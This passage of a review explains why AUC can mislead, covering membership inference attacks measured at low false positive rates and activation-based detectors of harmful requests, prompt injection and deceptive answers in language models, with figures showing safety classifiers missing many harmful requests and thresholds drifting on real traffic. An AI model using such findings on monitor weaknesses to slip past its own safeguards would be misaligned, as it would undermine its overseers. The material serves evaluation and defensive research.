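Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, defend precision-recall on different grounds. They scored random predictions 100 times at each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. The AUC stayed centred on .5, but at extreme ratios the runs that scored above .5 averaged about .75. The precision-recall area varied less around its baseline.

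We would expect a deviation of .25 if the rarer class had only one case, since a random ranking could put that case anywhere. The remedy is to test on more cases of the rarer class. The precision-recall area has sampling problems too, since estimated precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and classes very unequal, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes. The paper also points out that the ROC and precision-recall areas can rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' ROC curves cross, since otherwise the one with the higher ROC curve has the larger area on both measures.

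For someone who knows the prevalence and wants to know what fraction of alarms will be correct, precision is the right measure. The area under the precision-recall curve is less informative for this purpose because it averages precision over recall levels the user may never choose.

### Why privacy researchers turned to very low false positive rates

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers use such attacks to check how much a model reveals about the people whose data trained it. They judged these attacks mainly by accuracy or AUC until *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that an average is the wrong measure of privacy.

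"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks that guess whether a person's data was used to train a model. One is always right about a known .1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. If the first attack confidently picks out .1% of the members and no one else, its AUC is about .5005, barely above the .5 of random guessing.

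A real example is an attack that guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes little error on it. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, with 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most certain. On the 1% with the largest errors it was always right that the image was not in the training data. The attack's average success therefore came from recognising non-members. In a wider comparison, the ranking by accuracy differed from the ranking at a low FPR:

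| Attack on the image classifier | Accuracy | TPR at .1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Error threshold (Yeom and others) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack on unusual images (Long and others) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues' own attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, for a quick comparison, reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or 0.001%. It recommends these rates over precision because precision depends on what share of the records an attacker tries were in the training data, which is usually unknown.

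Later work has followed this advice. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares attacks by their TPR at 0.1% FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026) relies mainly on the TPR and the partial area at low FPRs, and reports the full AUC only as a supplement.

### Detectors of harmful requests and answers

Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they screen requests, because nearly all of them are harmless. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, built detectors that score a request from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the text. He fitted each detector to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and tested it on others, including harmless ones that look harmful. The first three rows are averages over 12 small language models:

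| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of activations, tuned to maximise AUC | .982 | .797 |
| Weighted sum based on the difference between class averages | .975 | .706 |
| Angle between the activations and a fitted direction | .962 | .607 |
| A deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | .94 | .30 |

Both measures rank the detectors in the same order, but the differences look small on AUC. The first two are .007 apart on AUC and .091 apart on TPR. The deployed classifier has an AUC of .94 but misses 70% of harmful requests at this limit. An update to the language model can lower the TPR much more than the AUC. Llorente-Saguer fitted a detector to the base version of Google's Gemma 3 and used it on the version trained to follow instructions. It had an AUC of .922 and a TPR of .175, compared with .979 and .751 for a detector fitted to the instruction-trained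 version.

At an FPR of 1%, even the best of these detectors would be a poor filter for the million messages, since it would flag about 10,000 harmless messages along with 80 harmful ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports TPRs at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% because blocking too many legitimate requests can make a safeguard unusable, but even 1% is high when attacks are rare.

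Quoting a TPR at 1% FPR also assumes that the threshold will still give an FPR of 1% in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four chat models and twelve kinds of harmful prompt, using four detectors that read the models' internal signals. They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's FPR rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the chat model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the FPR closer to 5% but showed that some kinds of harmful prompt had a low TPR despite a high AUC. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the FPR on realistic traffic and the TPR separately for each kind of harmful prompt.

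Detectors of harmful answers show a similar pattern with average precision. In *TRACE* (2026), a simple detector had an AUC of .851 on one set of answers but an average precision of only .489, while the two best had AUCs of about .98 and average precisions of about .89. On another set, one of those two had the higher AUC and the other the higher average precision. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a model reason before it judges whether text is unsafe or made up improves its accuracy, but can lower its recall when false alarms must be very rare.

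The AUC still suits some research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which studies what a language model's internal states contain, uses it as the main measure of how well those states separate truthful answers from deceptive ones, and leaves performance at strict FPRs to later work. But a developer who wants to use a detector based on those states would need to know how often it flags honest answers as lies.
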